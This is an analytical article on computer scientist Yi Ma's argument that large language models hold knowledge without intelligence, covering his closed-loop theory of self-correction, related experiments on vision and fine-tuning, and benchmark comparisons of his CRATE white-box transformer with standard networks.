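# Yi Ma's claims that scaling large language models will not yield intelligence

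## What did Yi Ma claim about large language models, and when?

Yi Ma (马毅) is a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). He argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, store vast amounts of human knowledge but lack the ability that produced it, and that adding more knowledge will not give them that ability. He also has a rival theory of what intelligence is, and he and his students have derived a family of neural networks from it.

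Ma studied automation and mathematics at Tsinghua University and took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2000. *大师讲堂预告* (2024), a lecture notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, lists posts at the University of Illinois, Microsoft Research Asia and ShanghaiTech University before he joined the Berkeley faculty in 2018. Much of his research starts from the regularity of real data. A photograph may consist of a million numbers, but the photographs people take fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, because their scenes vary in comparatively few ways. Mathematicians call such data low-dimensional, and they call a description sparse when only a few of its many coefficients differ from zero.

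In *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* (2025), a long interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, the host introduced Ma as the first director of HKU's School of Computing and Data Science, director of the university's data science institute and a visiting professor at Berkeley. The occasion for the interview was *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*, a new textbook Ma wrote with students and colleagues. According to HKU's *Prof. Yi Ma Featured on Machine Learning Street Talk*, the book brings several standard machine learning techniques into one framework based on compression. Ma also has a company, Yisheng Technology (忆生科技), which gives him a commercial stake in the alternative he recommends. That is a reason to check his comparisons with rival systems closely, but it doesn't affect whether his arguments are valid.

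### How developers train and scale a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Its developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did follow. For the last word of "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then shifts the network's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens and call it pretraining.

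The same penalty measures compression. If the logarithm is base 2, the penalty is the number of bits an efficient code would need to record the token, given the network's forecast. A network that predicts text better therefore compresses it better. Ma agrees that LLMs compress text but doubts that this amounts to understanding it.

Two further stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for results, such as a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. After release, the parameters normally stay fixed. A user's correction influences later replies in the same conversation because it is part of the text the model processes, but it does not carry over to the next conversation unless the developer has added an outside store of notes.

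Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged. Scaling is appealing because the average penalty per token in pretraining falls along a fairly predictable curve as these quantities grow, although each further gain of the same size requires several times the resources of the last. Nobody can tell from this curve which abilities a larger model will acquire, so people who accept the same curve can disagree about where scaling leads. Developers also rarely enlarge a model without changing anything else, which makes it hard to attribute any particular gain to scaling alone.

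### The dated record, 2023 to 2025

A year after the release of ChatGPT, Ma was lecturing on artificial intelligence at Chinese universities. Fudan University's *The Past, Present, and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) announces a talk on 7 December 2023, and the Shenzhen notice announces one with the same main title on 16 January 2024. The two abstracts are nearly identical. Ma wrote that the most basic objective of intelligence is to learn a compact and structured representation of the world that it senses. In the Shenzhen version he added that such a representation is "a memory", a word that became central to his later criticism of LLMs.

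In the Shenzhen abstract, Ma presents transformers, the type of network on which most LLMs run, as a success that his theory can explain, though he does not mention language models themselves. He objected that developers train networks "open-loop" when they ought to close the loop between the part of the system that encodes observations and the part that decodes them. The terms come from control engineering, the field in which Ma trained. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour whatever the temperature, while a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts. Ma wanted learning systems that compare their own predictions with what they observe and use the difference to revise their memory.

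He was optimistic, and in the English text he looked forward to autonomous systems that could "truly emulate the computational mechanisms of natural intelligence". The Chinese text beside it is more modest, referring to systems closer to natural intelligence. He gave no date for such systems in either language.

By September 2025, Ma was criticizing LLMs directly. On 11 September he spoke at the opening forum of the Inclusion conference on the Bund in Shanghai. 古 (2025), in *香港大学马毅指出当前AI仅具“知识”而非“智能”,自我纠错是关键*, reported the speech for the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网). The article quotes one sentence directly, which says in translation that large models have vast "knowledge" but do not have real "intelligence". In the reporter's paraphrase of the rest, Ma said that large models are static stores of knowledge that cannot understand their own contents, which is why they get basic logic wrong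 and "hallucinate", or state falsehoods fluently. He also said that the core of intelligence is the ability to verify and correct oneself by examining what one already knows, finding the errors and repairing them.

Ma set this in a four-stage history of intelligence. Species first accumulated knowledge in their DNA through mutation and selection. Individual animals then used brains and senses to learn within their lifetimes, and human groups later shared knowledge through language. The last stage, according to Huanqiu, is true artificial intelligence. Ma put today's large models at the first stage, arguing that they consume huge resources and have no individual memory or self-awareness.

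The interview of 13 December 2025 is Ma's fullest statement and the best evidence of how he reasons, because it runs for more than an hour and a half and he answers questions. It is available as an automatic transcript with many errors (the software rendered Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as "Nobel Weiner"), so only the clearer passages can be quoted reliably.

Ma repeated there that LLMs memorise, a word he uses more broadly than most people do. He means that they learn the statistical structure of data well enough to generate more data like it, which a model can do without repeating any sentence word for word. He said that human language is already the product of compression, a code in which people record what they have learned through their senses, and that an LLM compresses this code again. "We pretend that is understanding," he said. He also asked whether a model that has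 learned to solve logical problems through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning has grasped why the steps are necessary, or only emulates people who have.

Ma left open whether LLMs could ever reason abstractly. When the host asked him, he first replied that, going by the mechanism, "I don't think it actually needs to understand it." He then added that a conclusive answer would require knowing what understanding means, which science has not yet settled. He compared this to the problem Alan Turing faced in the 1930s, when mathematicians sensed a difference between what a procedure can and cannot compute but had no definition with which to prove it. In Ma's view, anyone who thinks memorising and understanding are the same should prove it, and anyone who thinks they differ should find a way to measure the difference.

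Ma thinks the human capacity for abstraction is a function of the brain that science can discover and engineers can reproduce in machines. By abstraction he means forming concepts, such as infinity, that go beyond anything observed. He said of the mechanism, "I don't think we have much clue."

This is clearly softer than the Shanghai speech. According to Huanqiu, Ma said in September that large models cannot understand what they contain. In December he thought they probably don't, but said that nobody could yet establish it. He may have changed his mind in those three months, but the change of setting is a simpler explanation. A journalist's summary of a keynote speech tends to leave out qualifications that a long conversation with a well-prepared host brings out.

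A second difference is harder to explain by the setting. In the interview, Ma still likened the AI industry to early evolution, with many groups trying designs more or less at random and the lucky ones surviving. But he described the process inside an LLM as the same mechanism by which people form empirical memories, which his own scheme places in the second stage, with animal brains. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about how the industry finds its designs and the second is about how a finished design learns. On that reading, in Shanghai he ranked the models themselves too low by his own standards when he grouped them with DNA.

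### Four claims and what would test them

Reports of Ma's views tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

Ma's best-documented claim is that LLMs hold knowledge without intelligence. The September version can be tested because Ma named the missing ability. One could give a model a body of knowledge containing an error that contradicts the rest, then see whether the model finds the contradiction without being prompted, repairs it, and still has the repair a week later. Consistent failure would support Ma, and consistent success would count heavily against him. The last condition would be open to some dispute, because a model could save its corrections in an outside file without changing its parameters, and Ma's word "static" could then describe the parameters but not the file. The December version is much harder to test. If a model can emulate reasoning without understanding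 it, even excellent performance cannot settle the matter until somebody supplies the definition that Ma says is missing. Until then, a model's failure on a logic puzzle would not confirm the claim either.

In the interview, Ma denied that accumulating knowledge ever turns into general ability: "No, it's not. Will never be." This is narrower than the headline version of his view on scaling, and he named no number of parameters or amount of computing power beyond which progress would stop. He said that even a system that had memorised everything the world knows would be lost in an environment that differed from all of it. The natural test is to hold the method fixed, enlarge the model, and measure its performance in situations that its training data did not contain. Ma is right if that performance stays flat while performance on familiar material improves, but his claim is in doubt if both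 improve together. In practice, it is hard to find situations that are really absent from trillions of tokens of text.

The strength of Ma's claim also depends on what "scaling" means. If it means only enlarging a pretrained network, he could be right, but it would matter little because developers now also use reinforcement learning, tools and many other methods. If it covers any way of improving LLMs, the claim is bold and far easier to prove wrong. His remarks on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning suggest he means the second, though he phrased them as questions.

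Ma's own words give the least support to the claim that expectations of artificial general intelligence will be disappointed. His comments on Machine Learning Street Talk are closer to an objection to the term. He argued that a mechanism that can revise its memory is already general, so the adjective adds nothing, while any particular stock of knowledge is limited and always will be. This implies that people who expect generality from a large enough stock of knowledge will be disappointed, but not that they will wait long for machines that do what they hoped for, because Ma thinks such machines are possible and gave no estimate of when they might arrive. The claim cannot be scored because he did not specify whose expectations he meant, for which year, or by what definition of general intelligence.

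His recommendation of principled, closed-loop systems is the oldest of the four, going back at least to the lectures of 2023 and 2024. It is also in one respect the easiest to check, since engineers can build the systems and compare them. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Ma, made a start by deriving a form of the transformer from a mathematical measure of how well a network compresses and organises its data. The recommendation would gain support if such a system matched ordinary networks at equal size and cost, or went on learning after release where they cannot. Well-funded attempts that kept falling behind would count against it. Ma told the Shenzhen audience that "practically competitive" networks were already within reach, but did not specify the task, the size or the margin.

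This recommendation is also logically independent of his criticism of LLMs, because LLMs might lack something essential that Ma's networks lack too. He comes close to conceding this. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that his book is mostly about the kind of intelligence people share with animals, namely forming and correcting memories, and that the mechanism behind scientific abstraction is still unknown. By his own account, a closed-loop system built to his specification would still be at the second of the four stages.

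Ma set no deadline or measurable threshold for any of these four claims. The closest he came was describing a test of existing models. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that about a year earlier his group had asked leading multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, simple questions about pictures, such as what is to the left of an object or how many objects are present. He said that most did worse than random guessing, and that the GPT and Gemini models did slightly better than chance but far worse than people. Anyone could put the same questions to newer models and compare their scores with chance and human performance, but Ma presented the result as a description of the state of the art and did not predict that later models would keep failing.

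## Why does Ma say that knowledge is not intelligence, and does the argument hold?

Ma's argument starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to learn knowledge of the world, which he and his co-authors give in *An Informal Introduction*, the first chapter of the 2025 textbook. Knowledge is what this ability produces, so a system could hold a great deal of it without having the ability. On Machine Learning Street Talk, the host compared knowledge to roads and intelligence to the company that builds them, and Ma took up the comparison. The company can build roads to places the existing network doesn't reach.

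The book's last chapter, *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence*, expresses Ma's closed loop as a formula. At time t, a system has an estimate p_t(x) of how the world's data are distributed. It uses the estimate to make a prediction x̂_t of the true value x_t, computes the error e_t = x_t − x̂_t, and uses the error to revise p_t into p_{t+1}. For Ma, intelligence is the process of revising p_t, and knowledge is whatever p_t contains at a given time. A pretrained model with fixed parameters is a single p_t, however much knowledge it contains.

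Part of Ma's conclusion follows from his definition of intelligence alone. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems could call a system with fixed parameters intelligent, but Ma's definition rules that out before anyone tests the system.

### The four stages

Ma supports his definition with the four-stage history he outlined in Shanghai, which the textbook gives in more detail.

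| Stage | Where the knowledge is | How it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetic (species) | DNA | Random mutation and natural selection |
| Ontogenetic (individuals) | Brains | Feedback from an individual's own errors |
| Societal | Natural language | Shared trial and error |
| Scientific | Mathematics and abstract concepts | Theories, deduction and attempts at refutation |

The textbook dates the first nervous systems to 550–600 million years ago, spoken language to 70,000–30,000 years ago, and abstract mathematics to the last two or three thousand years. Correction became faster at each stage. A species may need many generations of deaths to evolve an aversion to a poisonous berry, while an animal that falls ill can avoid the berry the next day. One person can warn another, and a chemist may be able to predict that a compound is poisonous before anyone eats it.

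Ma called the fourth and last stage "artificial intelligence" in the abstract of *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*, a conference talk he gave in April 2025, and "scientific intelligence" in the abstract of a 2026 talk with the same title. The earlier name refers to the 1956 Dartmouth proposal, which launched the field of AI and whose goals included machines that form abstractions and improve themselves. Ma thinks the field has spent the past decade on the lower stages.

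In the book, Ma and his co-authors call DNA "nature's pre-trained large models" and the development of models "artificial selection". A released LLM normally cannot edit its parameters, just as an insect cannot edit its genes. This comparison gives Ma a better reason than the Shanghai report did for placing today's models at the first stage, since a fixed model, like a genome, improves only from one generation to the next. The comparison does not hold within a training run, because mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, unlike the parameter changes in pretraining.

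### Language as a code, and the step to abstraction

Ma objects that an LLM only compresses language, which is already a code. This objection depends on what language leaves out. People use it to tell others, who have a similar model of the world, a small part of what they have learned by seeing, touching and moving. A reader who has tasted a lemon can connect the word "sour" to a sensation. An LLM trained only on text can learn that "sour" tends to appear near "lemon" and "vinegar", but it has never tasted anything sour. Ma does not object to learning by compression when the data come from the senses.

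Contact with the world does not explain all human knowledge, however, and Ma gives examples from mathematics. A child who can count to 500 realises at some point that counting never ends, although nobody has ever observed an infinite number of things. Geometry assumes that parallel lines never meet, which nobody could check by looking because the lines have no end.

The textbook makes the point more precise by distinguishing statistical induction from mathematical induction. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. After checking a thousand cases, one can be confident about the next, but only statistically. A proof by mathematical induction covers all cases. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². An LLM might write out this proof without grasping why it covers every number, which is the doubt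 Ma raised in the interview.

### What separates a language model from a cat?

The problem with LLMs cannot be that they "only compress", because Ma believes that animals learn by compression too. In *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022) proposed that every intelligent system, natural or artificial, looks for compact and structured descriptions of what it observes. They cited evidence that the brain represents visual objects in this way. According to the *Preface to Version 2.0*, the revised textbook is subtitled *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*, a subject that includes memory in animals such as cats as well as in computers.

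Ma therefore needs another difference, and possible candidates in his writings are grounding in the senses, self-correction and abstraction. Ma regards abstraction as an achievement of educated humans, so lacking it would not distinguish an LLM from a cat. A machine without it could still be as intelligent as an animal.

Grounding does separate a cat from a model trained only on text, but many LLMs now process images as well. When Ma's collaborators studied such models in 2023, most open ones used CLIP, a component trained to match pictures with captions, to turn images into numbers for the language model. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically but that DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, encoded very differently. They wrote 300 easy questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog was facing left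 or right. A model earned credit only if it answered both questions about a pair correctly, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most models scored below 25%, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher.

This is the test Ma described on Machine Learning Street Talk, and it is weaker evidence than he made it sound. The team chose the images because CLIP confused them, so the scores do not show how the models handled ordinary pictures. The models also dated from the autumn of 2023, two years before the interview, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced theirs.

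Tong and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP improved on only two of nine kinds of visual detail, which supports Ma's doubts about scaling, at least for this vision component. But when they combined CLIP's output with DINOv2's, LLaVA, an open multimodal model, improved its score from 5.5% to 16.7% without getting worse at following instructions. The new score is still below chance, but the improvement suggests that much of the trouble lay in the vision component rather than the language model. This fits Ma's view of language as a partial record, since a component trained on captions could easily miss details that captions leave out. If so, a better vision component could supply some of the missing grounding while the rest of the system remained an LLM.

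Self-correction is a better candidate. Ma's example is a cat that misses its target once and adjusts, without measuring the error with an instrument. An LLM also predicts, compares and adjusts during pretraining, using text in place of the world, but it normally cannot continue this process by itself after release. This is a real limitation, but it is doubtful that it amounts to a lack of intelligence. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories but can still reason well. They can use new information for a few minutes, much as an LLM can use a correction within a conversation. Ma could reply that such people need others to look after them for this reason, and that a whole species with the condition would not last long.

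Developers cannot solve the problem simply by continuing to train the model, because new training can damage old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) begins by demonstrating it in a small image classifier. When the network, trained on half the categories in a dataset, was then trained on the other half, its accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero.

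They then asked several multimodal models to name what was in a picture, and compared each model's accuracy with that of its vision component alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, CLIP alone was right 95.39% of the time, while a version of LLaVA built on CLIP was right 56.71% of the time. Further fine-tuning could make the answers worse. After training on handwritten digits, one version of LLaVA answered "The airplane is 8" when shown a picture of an airplane.

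Not all of this was forgetting. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has a single category for dogs, LLaVA labelled 98% of the Tibetan mastiffs in another dataset "dog". It still recognised the kind of animal, but limited its answers to the labels in its latest training data. Zhai and colleagues also found that a little fine-tuning of only the layer connecting vision to language, on one set of colour images, improved performance on other sets. Performance fell when they trained the model more or adjusted the language model as well.

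Later results give Ma's argument mixed support. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) cites figures for PaLM-E, a Google model designed to control robots. The version with 12 billion parameters showed 87.3% forgetting, and the version with 562 billion showed 3.9%. The larger version therefore had much less of a weakness that Ma's own group had documented. But the problem remains, and according to *Model-Dowser* (2026), many existing remedies need too much memory and computation to be practical for large models.

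### Does the training method limit the ability?

Ma's argument about abstraction rests mostly on how LLMs learn, but how a system arose does not settle what it can do. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, yet it produced brains that can prove theorems. Ma cannot easily dismiss this example, because in his own history of intelligence a blind and wasteful process led to all the later stages.

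Ma has two good replies. First, evolution tested living things against the world, while an LLM in pretraining learns only from what people wrote about it. Second, even if a crude process can produce understanding, pretraining may not have done so. A model that has seen a vast number of worked solutions might pass many tests by imitating them.

A stronger objection uses Ma's own principle of parsimony, the search for the simplest structured description of the data. Suppose a model has to predict the answers to sums of two three-digit numbers. It could store the answers to all 810,000 sums (counting order), but the method of adding digits and carrying takes far less space and produces the same answers. Here the best compression of the text is a rule about what the text describes, so a model that compresses well enough will have found the rule.

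Ma comes close to this idea. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that when a few points lie on a plane, the shortest record is a list of the points, but that with enough points it is shorter to record the plane. "Maybe abstraction has something to do with that," he said, adding that he didn't know.

The best reply is that real models fall well short of perfect compression. A network can get most sums right by using shortcuts but fail on unusual ones. The textbook also points out that cause and effect cannot be learned from distributions alone. Barometer readings fall before storms, but a record of readings and storms does not show whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm. This is a weaker objection to LLMs than it may seem, because their training text also describes experiments in which people intervened.

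Argument cannot settle this question, because the answer depends on what a particular model has learned. The textbook proposes a "Turing test", different from the original, for whether a system understands abstract concepts or relies on the statistics of examples, but gives no procedure for it. A practical substitute is to change the rules of a familiar task and see whether the model adapts.

### Learning by imitation and learning from results

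Chu, Zhai and colleagues, including Ma, ran such a test in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), using Meta's open model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so a king, 6, 5 and 3 could give 10 + 6 + 5 + 3. In the test, the prompt said that they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same cards required a different solution, such as (13 − 5) × (6 − 3). In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions and in the test had to use "left" and "right".

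The team also changed what the model saw, training it on black cards and testing it on red ones, or training it on routes in New York and testing it in other cities. All the models began with some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers then gave one version more SFT and another reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of computation for each in the rule-change comparisons. In RL, a checking program scored each answer and returned comments, and the model could try again.

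| What changed in the test | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Card rule, cards given as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card rule, cards given as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, route given as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, route given as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

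For the changed direction words, the scores are the percentage of individual steps the model got right. In every case, RL raised the score and further SFT lowered it. But RL's gains on the card rule were small, and the model still failed about 85% of those hands.

These results support Ma's view that copying answers is a poor way to acquire a flexible ability, and his emphasis on correcting errors. In the text version of the card game, RL with a single checking step improved performance under the changed rule by 0.48 percentage points, while ten steps improved it by 5.99 with the same computing budget. However, the researchers supplied the checker, so the model did not find its errors unaided.

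The system that adapted was an ordinary LLM, which is a problem for Ma's argument. Its architecture and pretraining stayed the same, and only the last stage of training changed, using RL, a method that developers already use widely. In the December 2025 interview, Ma grouped RL with SFT as ways of making a model emulate human reasoning, although his own experiment had found a large difference between them. He could still argue that RL produces a better kind of emulation. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as reproducing training examples almost exactly. Ma uses the word much more broadly, so a model that doesn't memorise by their definition could still memorise by his.

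The experiment also shows that imitation can be useful. When the team tried RL on Llama without any SFT, every run failed because the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not reward. After too much SFT, however, RL could not restore the model's ability to handle the new rule. Later work has weakened the contrast between SFT and RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier research in which fairly small models reasoned better after learning from a stronger model's answers than after RL.

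## What did Ma propose instead, and how well has it worked?

Ma's alternative rests on two principles from his 2022 paper with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and the computer scientist Heung-Yeung Shum. The first is parsimony, which concerns what to learn. The system should look for compact, structured descriptions. Under the second principle, self-consistency, the system learns by regenerating its observations from what it has stored and reducing the difference between the regenerated versions and the originals.

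Neither principle is enough alone. A classifier that turns every picture of a dog into the label "dog" is parsimonious, but nobody could reconstruct a particular dog from its output. Ma and colleagues write that "having a photographic memory is not intelligence." A system that stores every photograph can reproduce them all without having learned anything about dogs.

Parsimony, for Ma, means representing each kind of thing in its own flat region, such as a line or plane through the origin, at right angles to the others. Photographs of a rotating pen, for example, trace a curve through the space of possible images. A good network would straighten that curve into a line that points in a different direction from the line for cups. Parsimony in this sense does not require the greatest possible compression. The shortest program that outputs a dataset is generally impossible to compute, and it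 would probably be disorganized and hard to use.

### Measuring a representation

Suppose a network turns each of n inputs into a point with d coordinates, and let Z be the matrix whose columns are those points. The coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / (nε²)) ZZᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and ε is the precision, meaning the size of error the code may leave. ZZᵀ records how far the points spread in each direction, and the determinant combines these spreads into a kind of volume. Ma and colleagues compare the calculation to filling a container with beans of radius ε and counting them. The logarithm of the count is roughly the number of bits needed to say which bean a point falls in. The formula is an approximation that treats the points as draws from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud centred on zero.

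If the points fall into groups, and group k has n_k points Z_k, the rate reduction is

ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (n_k / n) R(Z_k).

It estimates how many bits per point one saves by knowing each point's group. The 2022 paper uses an unweighted average of the group rates, which gives the same result when the groups are equal in size.

For four points in the plane with ε² = 0.5, d/(nε²) is 1. If two points are at (1, 0) and two are at (0, 1), the determinant is 3 × 3 = 9, and R is ½ log₂ 9, or 1.585 bits. For each pair taken separately, the factor in front of ZZᵀ is 2 and the determinant is 5, so R is 1.161 bits. The reduction is therefore 1.585 − 1.161 = 0.424 bits. If all four points are at (1, 0), R is 1.161 bits for both the whole set and each pair, so the reduction is 0. If the pairs are 45 degrees apart, the reduction is 0.243 bits.

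Raising ΔR therefore pushes different groups towards right angles with each other. The points must have a fixed length, because otherwise a network could raise ΔR just by making every point longer.

### From the measure to a transformer

Ma's group first used this measure to build ReduNet, a network in which each layer moves the points a small step in the direction that raises ΔR fastest. Researchers can calculate its parameters from the data one layer at a time, without backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting every layer based on the error in the network's output. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that ReduNet had not performed competitively on large real datasets, and they proposed CRATE to close the gap.

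CRATE's tokens can be image patches or pieces of text. Its objective is to increase R, reduce the number of bits needed to code the tokens within a set of learned subspaces, and make most of the tokens' coordinates zero. Each layer takes one step to compress the tokens and another to make them sparse.

For the compression step, let U_k be a matrix whose columns span the k-th subspace. The layer projects the tokens onto this subspace, giving U_kᵀZ, and moves them so as to lower their coding cost there. The exact calculation requires a costly matrix inverse for every subspace. Yu and colleagues replace the inverse (I + A)⁻¹ with the approximation I − A, which leaves an expression containing (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ), a table of how similar each projected token is to every other. They then apply softmax, a function that turns each token's similarities into positive weights adding up to 1:

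(U_kᵀZ) softmax((U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ)).

Each token moves mainly towards the tokens most like it. This is a form of self-attention, the operation through which transformers pass information between tokens. A standard transformer runs several copies of self-attention in parallel, called heads, each with three learned matrices (query, key and value). In CRATE, each head corresponds to one subspace, and U_k serves as all three matrices.

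The other step tries to describe each token z with a few entries from a learned dictionary D:

ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ).

Here η is the step size, λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. If D is the identity matrix and ηλ is 0.2, the token (0.9, 0.1, −0.05) becomes (0.7, 0, 0). This step replaces the feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.

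The derivation is looser than the name "white-box" suggests. Yu and colleagues added the softmax so that similar tokens would influence one another, though the formula did not require it. The theory also specifies the matrix that recombines the heads, but they replaced it with a freely trained one because this sped up training. The model learns its subspaces and dictionaries by backpropagation on ordinary tasks, such as labelling images. CRATE's objective therefore determines the form of its layers, but training does not maximise that objective directly.

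Yu and colleagues checked whether the trained layers behave as intended. Averaged over 1,000 images, both compression and sparsity improved from layer to layer in most cases, and they improved much less in an untrained network. This is good evidence for their interpretation of what the layers do.

### Closed-loop transcription

CRATE on its own implements parsimony. For self-consistency, Ma and colleagues proposed closed-loop transcription. An encoder turns an observation x into a representation z, a decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂, and the same encoder turns x̂ into a new representation ẑ. The system then uses rate reduction to measure the distance between z and ẑ. It doesn't need to compare x with x̂ directly, which fits Ma's view that an animal has access only to what is inside its own brain.

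The encoder may fail to detect some errors. If it ignores colour, a red ball reconstructed as a green one produces the same z, and the loop detects no error. Ma and colleagues therefore train the encoder and decoder against each other. They adjust the decoder to reduce the distance between z and ẑ and the encoder to increase it, which exposes differences the encoder had missed. This can work only if the data have few enough dimensions relative to the representation. Ma's group has proved a version of the result for data lying on several flat subspaces, but Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that "we still don't know" whether it holds for general data.

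The same loop is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. When the system learns a new class of objects, training must also ensure that old representations come back unchanged after being decoded and encoded again. For example, a system that knows cats and is learning about trucks can regenerate cats from memory and check that they still encode as cats, so changes that would damage the old knowledge show up during training. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which a fixed-size network learned image classes one after another and any forgetting was "rather graceful".

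The closed loop is the part of Ma's programme that most directly addresses his complaint about LLMs, but it is less developed than CRATE. Yu and colleagues wrote that researchers had demonstrated it only with black-box networks such as ResNet, a standard image network. By then, Yu and colleagues had derived a white-box decoder, which runs the compression step in reverse, and they suggested joining it to the encoder in a loop. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of Ma's textbook, still presents the loop as the route to continuous self-correction, but its list of major changes since 2025 does not include a white-box version.

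### CRATE on images

CRATE is usually measured against the Vision Transformer (ViT), an ordinary transformer that takes image patches as tokens. Yu and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet-1K, a standard test in which a network assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
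| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE was close to ViT. But CRATE-Large scored slightly lower than a ViT with under a tenth as many parameters, and more than tripling CRATE's size from Base to Large added only half a percentage point. Ma said on Machine Learning Street Talk that the two are "very much on par" at similar sizes, which is fair at about 22 million parameters but overstates CRATE's results in the rest of this comparison.

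*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Ma also co-authored, traced much of the trouble to the sparsifying step, which has one-eighth as many parameters as the feed-forward block in a standard transformer. The researchers made the dictionary four times as wide, used a separate dictionary to turn the sparse code back into a token, and added the result to the original token instead of replacing it. With every version trained the same way, these changes raised accuracy by 5.3, 2.0 and 0.7 percentage points respectively, from 68.5% to 76.5%.

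They called the new design CRATE-α. With smaller image patches and pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, the Base version (72 million parameters) reached 83.2% and the Large version (254 million) 85.1%, so this time the larger network was clearly better. With patches 16 pixels wide, CRATE-α-Base still trailed the corresponding ViT, scoring 81.2% against the 84.0% that Yang and colleagues cite. To reach 83.2%, CRATE-α-Base needed patches half as wide, and so four times as many tokens per image.

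The improvement also brought CRATE closer to the design it was supposed to replace. CRATE-α's sparsifying block has two separate matrices of the same shape as those in a standard feed-forward block, and it takes two steps of ISTA, the classical sparse-coding algorithm behind the formula above. With only one step, it reduces to a standard feed-forward block with ReLU and a fixed offset. This may be a sign that engineers had found nearly the right block by trial and error. The theory led to the better block only after experiments had exposed the weakness of the first one.

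Yang and colleagues also trained a Huge version with 527 million parameters on images paired with captions. It classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 percentage points more than the Large version. They also trained a standard ViT-Huge for comparison, and it did better.

### What the attention maps show

CRATE's most distinctive result is that its attention maps, which show the patches of an image that contribute most to the network's answer, often trace the outlines of objects. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, after training CRATE only to label whole images. They scored the maps by mean intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area the two cover. The small and base CRATE networks scored 23.9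 and 23.6, against 14.1 and 19.2 for ViTs trained the same way.

However, ordinary ViTs scored 27.0 and 27.3 when trained with DINO, a method from Meta that learns from unlabelled images by matching different views of the same picture. CRATE's design therefore improved the score under ordinary label training, but switching an ordinary transformer to DINO improved it more. The longer CRATE paper also compares the two designs when both are trained with DINO. A ViT of about the same size as CRATE-Base was better at picking out objects, with an average precision of 2.4 against 1.6, and at classification, with 75.6% against 67.4%.

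Individual CRATE heads also seem to specialise in parts of animals, such as legs, ears or faces. Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that his group had not seen this so clearly in ViT. The examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked those heads by looking through the maps, so the examples do not show how many heads have such a clear role.

### CRATE on language

CRATE has lagged further behind on text, where the tests are most relevant to Ma's claims about LLMs. Yu and colleagues compared a 60-million-parameter CRATE with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The scores are the average penalty per token, using natural logarithms, so lower is better. Across four collections of text, CRATE averaged 4.61, compared with 4.25 for a GPT-2 of similar size (64 million parameters) and 3.87 for the standard 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

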